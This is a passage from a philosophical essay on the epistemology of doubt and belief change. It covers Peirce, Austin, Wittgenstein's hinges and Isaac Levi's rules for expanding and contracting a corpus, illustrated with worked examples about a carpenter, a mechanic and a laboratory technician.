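Poggiani observes that many philosophers apply a double standard, regarding believing at will as impossible and irrational but praising doubting at will as a valuable part of rational inquiry. By contrast, the American philosopher Hilary Putnam, in "Pragmatism and Moral Objectivity", attributed to the pragmatists the view that doubt requires justification just as much as belief does. According to Tiercelin (2007), in *Ethics and the Sceptical Challenge*, Putnam counted this opposition to scepticism among the pragmatists' four main contributions, along with fallibilism, the rejection of a sharp division between facts and values, and the primacy of practice in philosophy.

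If doubt needs a reason, and the mere possibility of error is not one because it applies equally to every belief, then nobody should doubt a belief only because it could be false. Because this conclusion is about what people ought not to do, the symmetry between beliefs is the most natural argument for prohibiting such doubt.

But if doubt needs a reason "just as much" as belief does, the principle favours neither. Suppose the carpenter finds another tape measure in a box of her late uncle's tools and has no idea whether he kept it for measuring or because it was broken. She has no reason to think it accurate or inaccurate, so she is entitled to neither belief nor doubt. Belief takes priority only if something else favours it, such as the presumption that, on Hookway's reading, Peirce granted to whatever we currently believe.

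*A Pragmatist Conception of Certainty* (2012) describes a strict version of the idea, due to Duncan Pritchard, that applies the same requirement to doubt and belief. A ground for doubting something must be more certain than the thing itself. In normal circumstances nothing is more certain than that I have two hands, so nothing could rationally compel me to doubt it. But a ground for believing something must also be more certain than what it supports, so I have no rational support for believing that I have two hands either.

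The demand for reasons is more useful if it applies to changes of mind rather than states of mind. Nobody needs a reason for having no opinion about whether the number of trees in Norway is odd. But giving up an opinion is a change, just as forming one is. If every change of mind needs a reason, a carpenter needs a reason to stop trusting her own tape measure and a reason to start trusting her uncle's. This supports the rule against reopening a settled belief without a reason, and when the reasons are evenly balanced, it favours the existing attitude.

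The principle that any change of mind needs a reason protects existing doubts as well as existing beliefs. A man who wakes at three in the morning unsure whether he turned off the gas, though nothing prompted the thought, would need a reason to stop wondering. The principle also assumes that staying as one is needs no reason. Applied to beliefs, this is exemption, the claim that a settled belief needs no justification. Symmetry between belief and doubt therefore supports prohibition, the claim that one should not reopen a settled belief without a reason, only for someone who already accepts exemption on other grounds. A defender of prohibition could instead argue that dropping a belief loses something useful, as a carpenter who puts away her only tape measure for no reason cannot measure her cuts until she finds another. Levi's theory depends heavily on a loss of this kind.

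In *Other Minds* (1946), the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin explained what counts as a reason for doubt, which Peirce had not done. Suppose someone says there is a goldfinch in the garden and, when asked how he can tell, mentions its red head. Austin held that anyone who objects that this is not enough must have in mind "some more or less definite lack". The objector might say that a goldfinch also needs the characteristic markings around its eye, or that woodpeckers have red heads too. If he cannot specify any lack when pressed, Austin thought it silly of him to keep saying that the evidence is not enough. "Enough is enough", Austin wrote, meaning enough, within reason and for present purposes, to leave no room for a competing description. The evidence does not have to show that the bird is not stuffed.

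Austin applied the same test to questions about whether something is real. Such a question must have what he called a special basis, meaning a particular way the thing might not be genuine. A goldfinch might be stuffed and an oasis might be a mirage, and there are recognised ways of finding out. If a metaphysician asks "Is it a real table?" without saying what could be wrong with it, we don't know how to answer. Austin compared him to a conjurer who asks a gentleman from the audience to confirm that a hat is perfectly ordinary. The gentleman agrees uneasily because he has no idea what to guard against. Similarly, the carpenter can check whether the hook on the end is bent, but "But is it really accurate?" gives her nothing specific to look at. Austin also does not require a speaker to rule out a possibility that nobody has any special reason to suspect. *Austin's Way with Skepticism Revisited*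 explains that, on his view, someone can know that the bird is a goldfinch without first doing enough to show that it is not stuffed.

Austin and Peirce agree almost exactly about human fallibility. Austin thought that nobody should say "I know, but I may be wrong". He took "I may be wrong" to mean that the speaker has a concrete reason to suspect a mistake in this particular case, not just that the speaker is a fallible human being. He compared this to promising: someone who is aware that he may break his word should not promise, but people make promises even though every human being is weak.

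Peirce and Austin apply the demand for a reason to different things. Austin was writing about what speakers may say to each other, so an objector can meet his condition by naming a definite lack, even if nobody feels any hesitation. In Peirce's terms, nobody would yet be in doubt. Austin also exempted less than Peirce did. He limited how much support a speaker must offer, but he still required the speaker to have some. A speaker who claims to know that the bird is a goldfinch must have learned to recognise goldfinches and have had a chance to see this one, and if his answer to "How do you know?" is unsatisfactory, the objector can deny that he knows.

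He came closer to exemption when he discussed what other people tell us. We are entitled to trust others, he wrote, unless we have some concrete reason to distrust them. He based this on the nature of conversation rather than the stability of beliefs. People talk to one another in the faith that the other person is trying to convey information, just as they play competitive games in the faith that their opponents are trying to win.

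Under Austin's test, an objector should not keep pressing an objection without saying what is missing. Whether this rule also covers someone thinking alone depends on how much private thought resembles conversation. Peirce thought the resemblance was close. In 1905 he described a person's thoughts as addressed to another self, one "just coming into life in the flow of time", and said that when we reason we are trying to persuade this critical self (CP 5.421). On that view, a carpenter who keeps asking herself whether her tape is really accurate, with no particular fault in mind, is behaving like Austin's silly objector. But an objector could also reasonably say, "I can't tell you what's wrong yet, so let me have a look." The test rules out an unspecific doubt as an objection, but not as a reason to look for a specific one.

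### What a doubt relies on

Wittgenstein wrote notes on doubt during the last year and a half of his life but did not live to revise them. His editors published them as *On Certainty* (1969). He was responding to the English philosopher G. E. Moore, who had claimed to know for certain, among other things, that "here is one hand" and that the earth had existed for a long time before his birth.

In *On Certainty*, Wittgenstein said that anyone who tried to doubt everything would not get as far as doubting anything, because "The game of doubting itself presupposes certainty" (section 115). He also asked whether one does not need grounds for doubt (section 122). In sections 341 to 343 he said that our questions and doubts depend on exempting certain propositions from doubt, just as a door can turn only if its hinges stay put. He held that this exemption belongs to the logic of investigating,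 and that we do not make it merely because we cannot investigate everything and have to make do with assumptions. Coliva, in *Wittgenstein et le pragmatisme*, regards this as the central idea of *On Certainty*.

The carpenter tests her tape by laying it along a steel rule. She relies on the rule, on her eyesight, and on the tape not stretching as she looks at it. If she also doubted all of these, she could not find out anything about the tape. Wittgenstein gives a more extreme example in section 125. If a blind man asked me whether I had two hands, I would not make sure by looking. If I doubted that I had two hands, I would have no reason to trust my eyes either.

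So some beliefs must stay in use whenever others are in question, but no single belief has to stay in use every time. The carpenter can test the tape against the rule today and the rule against a gauge tomorrow. The argument shows that she must leave some belief alone at each stage, but not which one, so it gives no special protection to her belief about the tape. It supports only the rule that she should not rely on a belief and doubt it in the same inquiry. For example, she cannot sensibly use the tape to check a plank while she is wondering whether the tape is accurate.

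Relying on something does not make it true. In *The Fixation of Belief*, Peirce wrote that people who ask how they ought to reason already assume that doubt and belief exist, that a person can pass from one to the other while thinking about the same thing, and that this passage follows rules binding on all minds. He concluded that asking whether these things are true could no longer be of much interest. Poggiani stresses that Peirce did not claim to have proved them. He meant only that inquiring into them would be pointless, since any inquiry would already take them for granted.

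Relying on something does not usually guarantee that it is correct. A steel rule, for example, can be inaccurate however much someone relies on it. Augustine's belief that he exists is one exception, because he would have to exist to be mistaken about it.

Coliva notes that for both Wittgenstein and Peirce doubt comes after belief, and that neither thinks a doubt is real merely because it is possible or that people can doubt at will. Section 4 of *On Certainty* is close to Peirce's view. Wittgenstein asks whether he can doubt that he has a brain, and answers that there are no grounds for doubting it, since everything counts in favor of it and nothing against it. He adds that one can still imagine a surgeon opening his skull and finding it empty, but he does not treat this possibility as a ground for doubt.

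In 1877, Peirce dismissed any discussion without a living doubt as idle. Wittgenstein was more cautious about what such a dismissal achieves. In section 19 of *On Certainty*, he imagines someone saying that he knows his hand is there because he is looking at it. A reasonable man will not doubt this, but a philosopher who denies the external world will reply that he was never concerned with that practical doubt, only with a further doubt behind it. Wittgenstein called this further doubt an illusion, but said that this has to be shown another way.

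Peirce and Wittgenstein disagree mainly about what kind of thing stays fixed. For Peirce, as Coliva explains, the things that nobody doubts are beliefs of the same kind as any others, only more stable. On her reading, Wittgenstein's hinges are not really beliefs. They are neither true nor false, nobody can know them, and they need no justification, because they help determine what counts as evidence for or against ordinary beliefs. She compares them to arithmetic. If someone puts two apples and three pears in a basket and later finds only four pieces of fruit, he will suppose that he miscounted or that somebody took one, not that two and three do not make five.

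Hinges can change. *Hinge Propositions and the Serenity Prayer* (Wright, 2004) quotes the passage in which Wittgenstein compares them to a riverbed (sections 96 and 97). Fluid propositions may harden into a channel for the others, and hard ones may become fluid again. But Coliva argues that people can revise a hinge only after it has become an ordinary empirical belief again. While it remains a hinge, nothing counts as evidence against it.

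Peirce and Wittgenstein also explain the fixed points differently. Coliva traces Peirce's trust in instinctive judgments to the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid. Wittgenstein said little about instinct. He thought people acquire their hinges from the community that raises them, by trusting the adults who teach them to speak and judge.

The carpenter's belief that her tape is accurate is not a hinge in this sense. If her joints stop closing, she has a positive reason to reopen the belief. If it were a hinge, she would have to look for the fault elsewhere, and perhaps conclude that the planks had changed length. Most settled beliefs resemble hers. They are supported by past evidence, in her case nine years of joints that closed, and new evidence of the same kind can overturn them. Peirce wanted to protect such beliefs only until a positive reason to doubt them appeared, but treating them as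 hinges would protect them even after that.

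## How does Isaac Levi turn the idea into rules for changing one's mind?

Peirce advised people to keep a settled belief until they had a positive reason to doubt it, but he said much less about which belief to give up once they had one. If the carpenter's joints stop closing, the fault may lie with her tape, her saw or her timber. Isaac Levi, who taught at Columbia University from 1970, tried to provide rules for such cases. He treated changing one's mind as a decision, with options, aims and possible losses, and stated the rules using logic and probability.

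### Justifying changes of belief

Levi accepted that a person does not have to justify to herself the beliefs she already holds, but he added that she should be able to justify any change she makes to them.

In *Pragmatism and Change of View* (1998), Levi described foundationalists as asking people to justify their current beliefs from premises and principles that certify themselves. Many of their critics give up on self-certifying premises but still want current beliefs justified, and hope to do it by showing that the beliefs fit together in a satisfactory system. Pragmatists give up both demands. They think nobody can justify their current beliefs, but do not conclude that people should abandon them. Levi cited Peirce's remark about merely writing down a question in support of this view.

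*The Pragmatism of Isaac Levi* (Olsson, 2006) discusses an example from one of Levi's books. Before the invasion of Iraq, George W. Bush and his advisers presumably had no doubt that Saddam Hussein possessed weapons of mass destruction. On Levi's view, they did not have to justify this belief to themselves, though they arguably did have to justify it to the public and the United Nations. They also needed a reason when they later changed their minds. The example is uncomfortable for Levi because the same certainty made it seem pointless to let the weapons inspectors finish their work.

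Levi called theories that judge a belief by where it came from "pedigree epistemology". They include foundationalism and reliabilism, which counts a belief as knowledge only if the person acquired it in a reliable way. Levi (1983), in *Truth, fallibility and the growth of knowledge*, replied that centuries of criticism suggest our interesting beliefs are "born on the wrong side of the blanket". He wanted epistemologists to study how to improve knowledge instead of where it came from. Suppose a sailor learned from a superstitious uncle that a falling barometer means bad weather. A pedigree theorist asks whether the uncle was a good source, while Levi asks whether the sailor has any reason to change the belief now and whether the change would be an improvement.

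Olsson thinks Levi goes too far here, because a belief's pedigree matters when people share knowledge. A passenger deciding whether to trust the sailor's forecast has good reason to ask where the sailor learned forecasting. But the passenger is deciding whether to adopt a belief, and Levi's exemption covers only beliefs a person already has.

### What a person takes for granted

Levi's rules apply to full beliefs, which a person takes as certainly true and uses to rule out alternatives. In *Belief, Doubt, and Evidentialism* (2008), Levi wrote that he was fairly confident, but not absolutely certain, that the United States bought Alaska in 1867. He was absolutely certain that William Seward, who negotiated the purchase, had his permanent residence in Auburn, New York, for most of his life. Only the belief about Auburn was a full belief.

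A person's corpus, written K, consists of her full beliefs at a given time and everything that follows logically from them. A proposition is a serious possibility for her if it is consistent with K. For Levi it was seriously possible that the sale took place in 1868, but not that Seward spent most of his life in Boston. The Boston claim is logically possible because it contains no contradiction, but it was inconsistent with Levi's corpus.

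Levi's distinction between logical and serious possibility is a more exact counterpart of Peirce's contrast between real and hypothetical doubt. Someone who imagines a way a full belief could be false has found a logical possibility, but this alone gives her no reason to treat it as a serious one. The match is imperfect because Peirce's real doubt is the disturbance of a habit, whereas Levi counts a question as open whenever the corpus leaves it unanswered. For example, a person with no opinion about the number of trees in Norway has an open question in Levi's sense but no real doubt in Peirce's.

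Nobody believes all the logical consequences of their beliefs, so Levi treated a corpus as a set of commitments. In *Are Full Beliefs an Abstraction from Credal States?*, Levi (1999) imagined Jones, who fully believes that Bill is Joe's father. Jones would say so if asked, and would invite Joe to a party for Bill's children. When Jones learns that Joe is married to Sue, he becomes committed to believing that Bill is Sue's father-in-law, even if he hasn't worked it out. When he does work it out, he fulfills a commitment he already had, and his corpus stays the same.

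Treating beliefs as commitments also lets Levi answer the objection that people cannot believe or doubt at will. If beliefs were only dispositions that the world produces in us, nobody would control how they change, and rules for changing one's mind would be useless. But people do control which commitments they take on, much as they control which promises they make. Olsson doubts that this is enough, because a theory of commitments has no bearing on actual inquiry unless undertaking to believe something makes a person more likely to believe it. Philosophers who think of beliefs as dispositions would deny that undertaking has this effect.

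Full belief also requires more than a probability of 1. Suppose someone will toss a fair coin until it lands heads. The probability that the game will end after finitely many tosses is 1, yet it might go on for ever. Levi holds that every full belief has probability 1, but that a person can also assign probability 1 to something while still regarding its falsehood as seriously possible. Tamminga (2003) points out in *A Critical Exposition of Isaac Levi's Epistemology* that this has an awkward result, since nobody can find out what is in a person's corpus just by checking which propositions that person gives probability 1.

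### Adding, removing and replacing beliefs

Levi thought that every change in a corpus consists of expansions and contractions.

Expansion adds a belief and removes nothing. The result, K+p, contains everything in K, the new belief p, and whatever follows from them together. When Jones learned about the marriage, he expanded his corpus and also became committed to the belief about the father-in-law.

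Contraction removes a belief without adding its negation. The result, K÷p, contains only beliefs from the original belief set K, and p does not follow from them. Suppose Jones wants to stop believing that Bill is Sue's father-in-law. Removing that belief alone is not enough, because it follows from his beliefs that Bill is Joe's father and that Joe is Sue's husband. He must also give up at least one of these, and logic alone does not determine which.

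Revision adds a belief that may conflict with the corpus and keeps the result consistent. Logicians define it by a formula known as the Levi identity:

K\*p = (K÷¬p)+p

Suppose Jones revises his corpus to include the belief that Joe has never married. He first contracts the corpus by removing the negation of that belief, that Joe has at some time married, which forces him to drop the belief that Joe is married to Sue. He can then add the new belief without contradiction and keep believing that Bill is Joe's father.

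*From Doyle to AGM* (Almeida and Casals, 2026), a survey for people who want to build belief change into computer systems, still presents these three operations as the core of the field. AGM stands for Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, whose 1985 theory became the standard model. Levi gave revision only a marginal role in real changes of mind. This fits his approach, because a reason to stop believing something is seldom also a sufficient reason to believe the opposite. After contraction, a person can investigate the question without first adopting the opposite belief.

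The formulas define the results of a change but do not show when to make one. For expansion, Levi distinguished two cases.

In routine expansion, a person decides in advance to trust a source, such as an instrument, a witness or her own eyesight, and then adds whatever it reports to her beliefs, without choosing the answer herself. Since no source is perfectly reliable, even one she has good reason to trust may lead her to add something that contradicts what she already believes.

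In deliberate expansion, a person chooses among answers that her corpus leaves open. In *How infallible but corrigible full belief is possible* (2016), Levi amends William James and describes the aim as seeking information and avoiding error. These aims conflict, since the surest way to avoid error is to conclude nothing. Levi's rule for balancing them uses two numbers for each possible answer. Q is the probability that the answer is true, and M is the value of the information gained by ruling it out. The M values for all the answers add up to 1. A third number, q, between 0 and 1, is higher the more willing she is to risk error for information. She should reject an answer exactly when Q is less than q times M.

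Suppose a mechanic knows that exactly one of three parts is keeping a car from starting: the battery, the starter motor or the fuel pump. She gives them probabilities of 0.85, 0.12 and 0.03, and considers ruling out any one of them equally informative, so each M is one third. If her boldness is 0.5, she rejects every answer with a probability below about 0.17, which leaves only the battery. With a boldness of 0.2, the threshold is about 0.07, so she rejects the fuel pump and stays undecided between the battery and the starter. With a boldness of 0.05, the threshold is about 0.017, and she rejects nothing.

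If she concludes that it is the battery, this becomes a full belief with probability 1, although a moment earlier she gave it a 15 per cent chance of being false. Levi accepted this. The risk of error counted against expanding while the question was open, but once she has expanded, she judges later possibilities by her new corpus.

Adding a belief back after removing it (contraction) does not always restore everything a person believed before. In the AGM theory it does, a principle called Recovery, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) gives a counterexample. A man reads in a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, and believes it. He then learns that the book is a novel and stops believing that she had any children. When a reliable source tells him that she did have a child, he should believe that, but he has no reason to believe again that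 she had both a son and a daughter.

Levi rejected Recovery too. In his example, which Tamminga quotes, someone believes that a patient was HIV positive, received a drug, and later tested negative. If she gives up the belief that the patient received the drug, she will also give up the belief that the test was negative. Regaining the first belief does not restore the second, unless she was firmly convinced that the drug always works. So a person who reopens a belief and then settles it the same way can end up with fewer beliefs than she started with. This possible loss is a reason not to reopen a belief without cause, which gives the prohibition claim some of the support it lacked earlier.

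### Why evidence alone cannot undo a certainty

A separate operation for removing beliefs can seem unnecessary, because probability theory already has a way to weaken them. When someone learns a piece of evidence e, she replaces her probability for a hypothesis h with its probability given e:

P(h | e) = P(e | h)P(h) / [P(e | h)P(h) + P(e | ¬h)P(¬h)]

If h has probability 0.999, the odds are 999 to 1 in its favour. Evidence that is 1,000 times more likely if h is false changes the odds to 999 to 1,000, and the probability falls to about one half. But if h has probability 1, then ¬h has probability 0. The last term in the formula is then 0, so the top and bottom are equal and h keeps probability 1 whatever the evidence.

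| Probability at the start | After one such piece of evidence | After two independent pieces |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.009 | 0.00001 |
| 0.999 | 0.4997 | 0.001 |
| 0.999999 | 0.999 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Even someone who starts with a probability of 0.999999 is in real doubt after two pieces of evidence, but no amount of such evidence would lower the probability of a full belief. Because Levi gave every full belief probability 1, he needed contraction to explain how anyone could rationally lose one.

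Once a person has contracted her corpus, evidence can again change the probability of the belief she has reopened. Levi held that she is committed to a rule that sets her probabilities for each corpus she might have, including ones smaller than her present corpus. When she contracts, the rule gives the reopened belief a probability. If that probability is 0.9, one piece of evidence like those in the table reduces it to less than 0.01.

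Levi rejected the alternative of never giving any factual belief probability 1, because he thought it failed to describe how people inquire. A statistician who estimates an average takes for granted that the answer is a single real number. She may have no idea which number, but she does not set aside a small probability for its being a pair of numbers. Without some such assumptions, she would have no definite range of answers to investigate.

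The formula also requires certainty about something, because a person who conditions on e gives e probability 1. If she later suspects that she misread the instrument, she faces the same problem with e. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey avoided this with a rule that lets experience shift probabilities without making anything certain. Levi did not recommend the rule but agreed that his own framework could represent it. The case for contraction therefore rests mainly on the claim that every inquiry takes something for granted, which is close to what Wittgenstein said about hinges.

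### Two occasions for giving up a full belief

Levi allowed only two occasions for contracting a corpus. One arises when a routine, such as an observation or a report, makes the corpus inconsistent by adding something that contradicts it. The person must then contract and can choose only how. This is Levi's version of Peirce's surprise.

The other is that a rival theory deserves a hearing. Until the early 1980s, most physicians considered it settled that bacteria could not thrive in stomach acid. Then some researchers proposed that a bacterium caused most stomach ulcers. For a physician whose corpus excluded such bacteria, the proposal was not a serious possibility. Its probability was 0, so no biopsy could raise it, and she would have had to explain any bacteria on the slide as contamination. Any test she ran while keeping that corpus would have begged the question against the proposal.

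To give the new theory a fair hearing, she has to contract until her corpus excludes neither it nor the old view. She does not have to think the new theory likely. She keeps the beliefs that do not bear on the dispute, such as her beliefs about how to stain a slide, and uses them to run a test whose result she has not already assumed.

Levi thought that only some rivals deserved this treatment. "There must be some inducement to incur the loss of information", he wrote, and the benefits of hearing the rival must outweigh the drawbacks. A rival may deserve a hearing if it explains an anomaly, something that the current theory ought to explain but cannot. For example, ulcers often came back when patients stopped taking drugs that reduced stomach acid, and an infection that the drugs had not cured would explain why. Someone who simply asserts that tight hats cause ulcers provides no such inducement.

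This occasion stretches Peirce's notion of a positive reason. The physician reopens the question because the rival theory would be valuable if it were true, not because she worries that her own belief is false. By the standard of her own corpus, her belief is certainly true. Levi held that a person who contracts always gives up information she regards as free from error, so she cannot do it to avoid error. The physician must see value in a theory she is certain is false. People can do this, since they often recognise that a mistaken theory would have explained a great deal, but it is an odd state of mind in which to begin an experiment.

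### Choosing what to drop

When a person has to contract, Levi's rule is to lose as little informational value as possible. Suppose a laboratory technician fully believes the law that pure tin melts at 232 °C. She heats a sample she knows to be pure, and her thermometer shows 215 °C when it melts. She routinely accepts the thermometer's readings, so she adds the report that this sample melted at 215 °C, which makes her corpus inconsistent.

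On Tamminga's account, Levi gives her three options. She can drop the report and return to her old corpus, but without the belief that the thermometer is reliable. She can drop the law and keep the report. Or she can drop both and keep only what the first two options have in common.

To compare them, she needs a measure of information. Levi measured the information in a corpus by what it excludes. If the relevant possibilities are divided into three groups with weights that add up to 1, the value of a corpus is 1 minus the weight of everything it leaves open. An inconsistent corpus leaves nothing open, so it scores a perfect 1 even though it is useless. Each way of removing the inconsistency lets some possibilities back in, and their weight is the information lost.

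Suppose we give a weight of 0.1 to the law being true and the report wrong, 0.4 to the law being false and the report right, and 0.5 to both being wrong. The first weight is small because a true law would tell the technician how every other sample of pure tin will behave, leaving only one thermometer to question. The Stanford Encyclopedia likewise notes that people should generally keep laws of nature over single facts, because laws explain more.

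Suppose instead that the reading came from the laboratory's reference thermometer, which the staff use to calibrate all the others. If she distrusts it, hundreds of other measurements would come into question. The weights might then be 0.4 for the law being true and the report wrong, 0.4 for the law being false and the report right, and 0.2 for both being wrong.

| Way out | What she leaves open | Loss with an ordinary thermometer | Loss with the reference thermometer |
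|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the report | Law true, report wrong | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Drop the law | Law false, report right | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Drop both | Either of these | 0.5 | 0.8, or 0.4 after Levi's adjustment |

With the ordinary thermometer, the technician should drop the report and keep the law. With the reference thermometer, the law and the report are tied. If she only added up weights, she would have to choose one to drop arbitrarily, since dropping both loses twice as much. Levi thought that a tie called for suspending judgment, so he adopted a "damped" measure of value. When two options are equally good, this measure counts keeping only what they share as no worse than either. The technician should therefore drop both the law and the report. She can then heat the sample again with a different instrument and use the rule for deliberate expansion to settle the question.

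After dropping both the law and the report, she still rules out that both are wrong, because each of the other ways out excludes it. For example, tin might melt at 225 °C and the thermometer might also read ten degrees low. A cautious technician would probably want to leave that possibility open too, and she would have to contract further.

Levi's weights measure information, which he kept separate from probability of truth. With an ordinary thermometer, the technician keeps the law because giving it up would lose more information, not because the thermometer is more likely to be at fault. The usefulness of a belief is not evidence for it, so this may seem like wishful thinking, but Levi answers that the technician cannot yet ask which is more likely to be wrong. Her old corpus gave the law probability 1, and her inconsistent corpus gives no usable probabilities. She can compare the law and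 the thermometer fairly only from a corpus that leaves both open.

Tamminga raises a different objection about where the numbers come from. Levi mentions simplicity, precision and explanatory power as sources of informational value, but he says the assessment depends heavily on what the inquirer wants to know. Tamminga complains that without independent criteria, people can choose the values that produce the result they want. If the technician swapped the weights of 0.1 and 0.4, the same rule would have her give up the law. Valuing all the logically available contractions equally would not solve the problem, because she would then lose everything except logical truths, according to a proof by Sven Ove Hansson and Olsson that Tamminga cites.

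The objection is strong against Levi's precise measure but weaker against his advice, which requires only a ranking of the losses. Most technicians would agree that losing confidence in one cheap thermometer is a smaller loss than losing the melting point of tin, although none could say whether it is four times smaller. When people rank the losses differently, Levi's theory clarifies their disagreement but does not settle it.

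### When the corpus contradicts itself

The example assumes that the technician can compare her options while her corpus is inconsistent. In classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, so her corpus now implies every proposition, including both that tin melts at 232 °C and that it does not. Gärdenfors called this state "epistemic hell". No proposition is consistent with her corpus, so nothing is seriously possible for her, and she has no standard for telling a sensible plan from a foolish one.

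Olsson argued in 2003 that Levi had left no rational way out of an inconsistent corpus. Any reasoned escape would have to start from the technician's current corpus, which is useless for reasoning. Tamminga notes that Levi seems to assume the technician still remembers which corpus she had before the reading and still has her old informational values, and so wonders how inconsistent an inconsistent corpus really is.

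Levi conceded the point in *Contracting From Epistemic Hell is Routine* (2003). A person in an inconsistent state cannot use deliberation to decide how to leave it, but she can follow a routine that she designed earlier, when her corpus was consistent. The technician decided in advance to accept the thermometer's readings, and she can also decide in advance what to do if one of them contradicts a published melting point. She might write in her laboratory handbook that she will discard such readings from ordinary thermometers, but suspend judgment and repeat the measurement if the conflict involves the reference thermometer. She would then compare the losses in the table when she writes the handbook, while her corpus is still consistent.

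This works well for conflicts that people can foresee. Airline pilots, for example, prepare checklists for instruments that disagree. Unforeseen conflicts are harder to handle because only a very general routine will cover them, such as returning to the last consistent corpus and distrusting the new information. Such a routine will sometimes make her discard an important observation. Levi's reply therefore shows that someone can leave an inconsistent state in a way she has good reason to endorse beforehand, but not that this will be the best way.

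Otávio Bueno questions whether inconsistency is so bad. Bueno (2010), in *Why Inconsistency Is Not Hell*, traces the trouble to classical logic, in which a contradiction implies everything. In paraconsistent logics it does not. Bueno and da Costa (2007), in *Quasi-truth, paraconsistency, and the foundations of science*, combine such a logic with the idea that scientific theories are only "quasi-true", or roughly, true as far as scientists' partial knowledge of a subject goes. They conclude that scientists can rationally entertain inconsistent theories. On this approach the technician could hold both the law and the report for a while without having to conclude that there is a laboratory on the moon, and could use her other beliefs to work out what had gone wrong.

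This describes how people usually behave on noticing a conflict more accurately than Levi's account does, but it would require changes in his theory. He treated classical logic as part of a core that no inquirer revises, and he defined serious possibility as consistency with the corpus. If the corpus can be inconsistent, he needs another definition. Levi would also have to explain why a technician who can reason comfortably with a contradiction should still contract, since she has less need to resolve it.

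A more recent criticism accepts Levi's routines but disputes when people should distrust them. In *A Peircean Approach to Programs for Routine Expansion of Belief*, Stroh (2021) considers cases where a settled belief conflicts with results from the source an inquirer considers most reliable. Stroh argues that Levi's way of handling these conflicts clashes with Peirce's criticisms of the non-scientific methods of settling opinion. But Levi's legitimate concern with avoiding error counts against simply siding with the source, so Stroh supplements the Peircean approach to account for it.

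The technician's case shows how such a clash could arise. Suppose she discards the reading of 215 °C and the thermometer that produced it, tries another, and gets 215 °C again. Discarding the second thermometer still means a loss of only 0.1, against 0.4 for discarding the law. If she treats each conflict separately, she could go on discarding thermometers without ever doubting the law. She would be following a rule for minimising loss, but she would look very much like someone practising Peirce's method of tenacity.

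Levi's other occasion for contraction offers her a way to stop. She no longer believes that the tin melted at 215 °C, but she still believes that five thermometers gave that reading, and five instruments with exactly the same fault are an anomaly. The hypothesis that this tin really does melt at 215 °C would explain the anomaly, so she may have reason to give it a hearing. But to notice the anomaly, she has to keep a record of the readings she rejected and look at them together, and a routine that deals with one conflict at a time does not require this.

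## How can a belief be free of doubt and still open to correction?

The laboratory technician gives her figure for the melting point of tin a probability of 1 until she has reason to reopen the question. Levi thought a person can be certain of something today and rightly stop being certain of it next week. Peirce's view is less clear, because some of his remarks require a belief to be both certain and open to correction, while others seem to rule this out.

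In 1905 Peirce wrote that people must regard whatever they do not doubt at all as "infallible, absolute truth" (CP 5.416). He meant that nobody can be free of doubt about something while also thinking it may be false, not that undoubted beliefs are always true. Yet in *Principles of Philosophy*, the first volume of his *Collected Papers*, he defines fallibilism as the doctrine that "our knowledge is never absolute" (CP 1.171).

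His maxim "Do not block the way of inquiry", from his 1898 Cambridge lectures, seems to favour fallibilism too. Migotti (2005), in *The Key to Peirce's View of the Role of Belief*, notes that Peirce drew it from a more basic rule, that anyone who wants to learn must not be satisfied with what he already inclines to think. Olsson discusses the four ways of blocking inquiry that Peirce listed: asserting a matter of fact with absolute certainty, declaring that something can never be known, calling a fact inexplicable because nothing lies beneath it, and claiming that a law has reached its final and perfect form. Peirce's example of the second was the French philosopher Auguste Comte, who said that humanity would never learn the chemical composition of the stars. The spectroscope soon proved him wrong. The ban on absolute certainty is hard to reconcile with Peirce's own account, in which anyone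 with a settled belief is absolutely certain of it.

### Three claims that conflict

In 1980 Levi turned this awkwardness into a formal conflict. According to Boyd, he attributed three claims to Peirce:

- **Corrigibility:** a person may come to have good reason to revise any belief she holds.
- **Categorical fallibilism:** a person should never dismiss the falsity of any matter of fact as not seriously possible. Every possibility that logic and mathematics leave open is a serious one.
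- **The knowledge standard:** what a person knows determines which possibilities are serious for her, as it does in Levi's own theory.

Suppose a genealogist knows that her great-grandfather came from Cork. By the knowledge standard, it is not seriously possible for her that he came from Dublin, because that contradicts what she knows. But neither logic nor mathematics rules out Dublin, so by categorical fallibilism it is seriously possible. She cannot accept both conclusions, and the same argument applies to every other fact she might know. If she keeps both principles, she must conclude that she knows no facts.

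Let K be her corpus, and let UK be what Levi called the "urcorpus", which contains only the truths of logic, set theory and mathematics. Suppose p is in K.

1. ¬p is inconsistent with K, so ¬p is not seriously possible (the knowledge standard).
2. If ¬p were consistent with UK, it would be seriously possible (categorical fallibilism).
3. So ¬p is inconsistent with UK, which means that p is in UK.

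Since this holds for every p in K, and K contains the urcorpus UK, K is the same as UK. Levi held that no inquirer ever has reason to give up anything in the urcorpus. Everything an inquirer knows is therefore incorrigible, which contradicts corrigibility.

Peirce might have resisted the last step. He had seen people give up the seemingly undeniable principle that a whole is always greater than any of its parts, so he had some reason to think even mathematical beliefs are open to revision. But this would not have helped him much, because a person whose corpus has shrunk to mathematics has no factual beliefs left to correct.

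### Certain today, corrected tomorrow

Levi rejected categorical fallibilism and kept the other two claims. He had started out as a fallibilist, and Olsson quotes his later remark that in the 1960s he avoided the problem only "by remaining in a fog of confusion". By 1971 he had concluded that a person can accept corrigibilism while rejecting fallibilism.

A belief can be free of doubt and still open to correction because doubt and openness to correction concern different questions. If someone asks the genealogist whether her great-grandfather might have come from somewhere other than Cork, she answers no. If someone asks whether she might one day have good reason to stop believing he came from Cork, she can answer yes, since a parish register could turn up that records his baptism under a Dublin address. The first question is about her great-grandfather and the second is about her own future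 opinions, so she can be certain about the first without being certain about the second.

This position is consistent but slightly uncomfortable. As long as she is certain about Cork, she has to think that any such register would be misleading. She therefore foresees that good evidence might one day lead her to give up a true belief. Levi accepted this because, given what she now believes, that is what would happen.

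On this view, certainty does not block inquiry as long as people can retreat from it, and Levi used Peirce's maxim to argue that they always can. Suppose the genealogist's cousin is equally certain that the man came from Dublin. Levi held that both can always retreat to just the beliefs they share and investigate from there without begging the question. As Levi read them, the philosophers Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend had argued that some rival theories share no common ground from which anyone could compare them. Levi replied that this view blocks inquiry, and that pragmatists should accept it only if somebody proves that no such common ground is possible.

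However, the genealogist could go her whole life without using this retreat, so Levi also needed to explain what would give her a reason to use it.

### Aiming at the final truth

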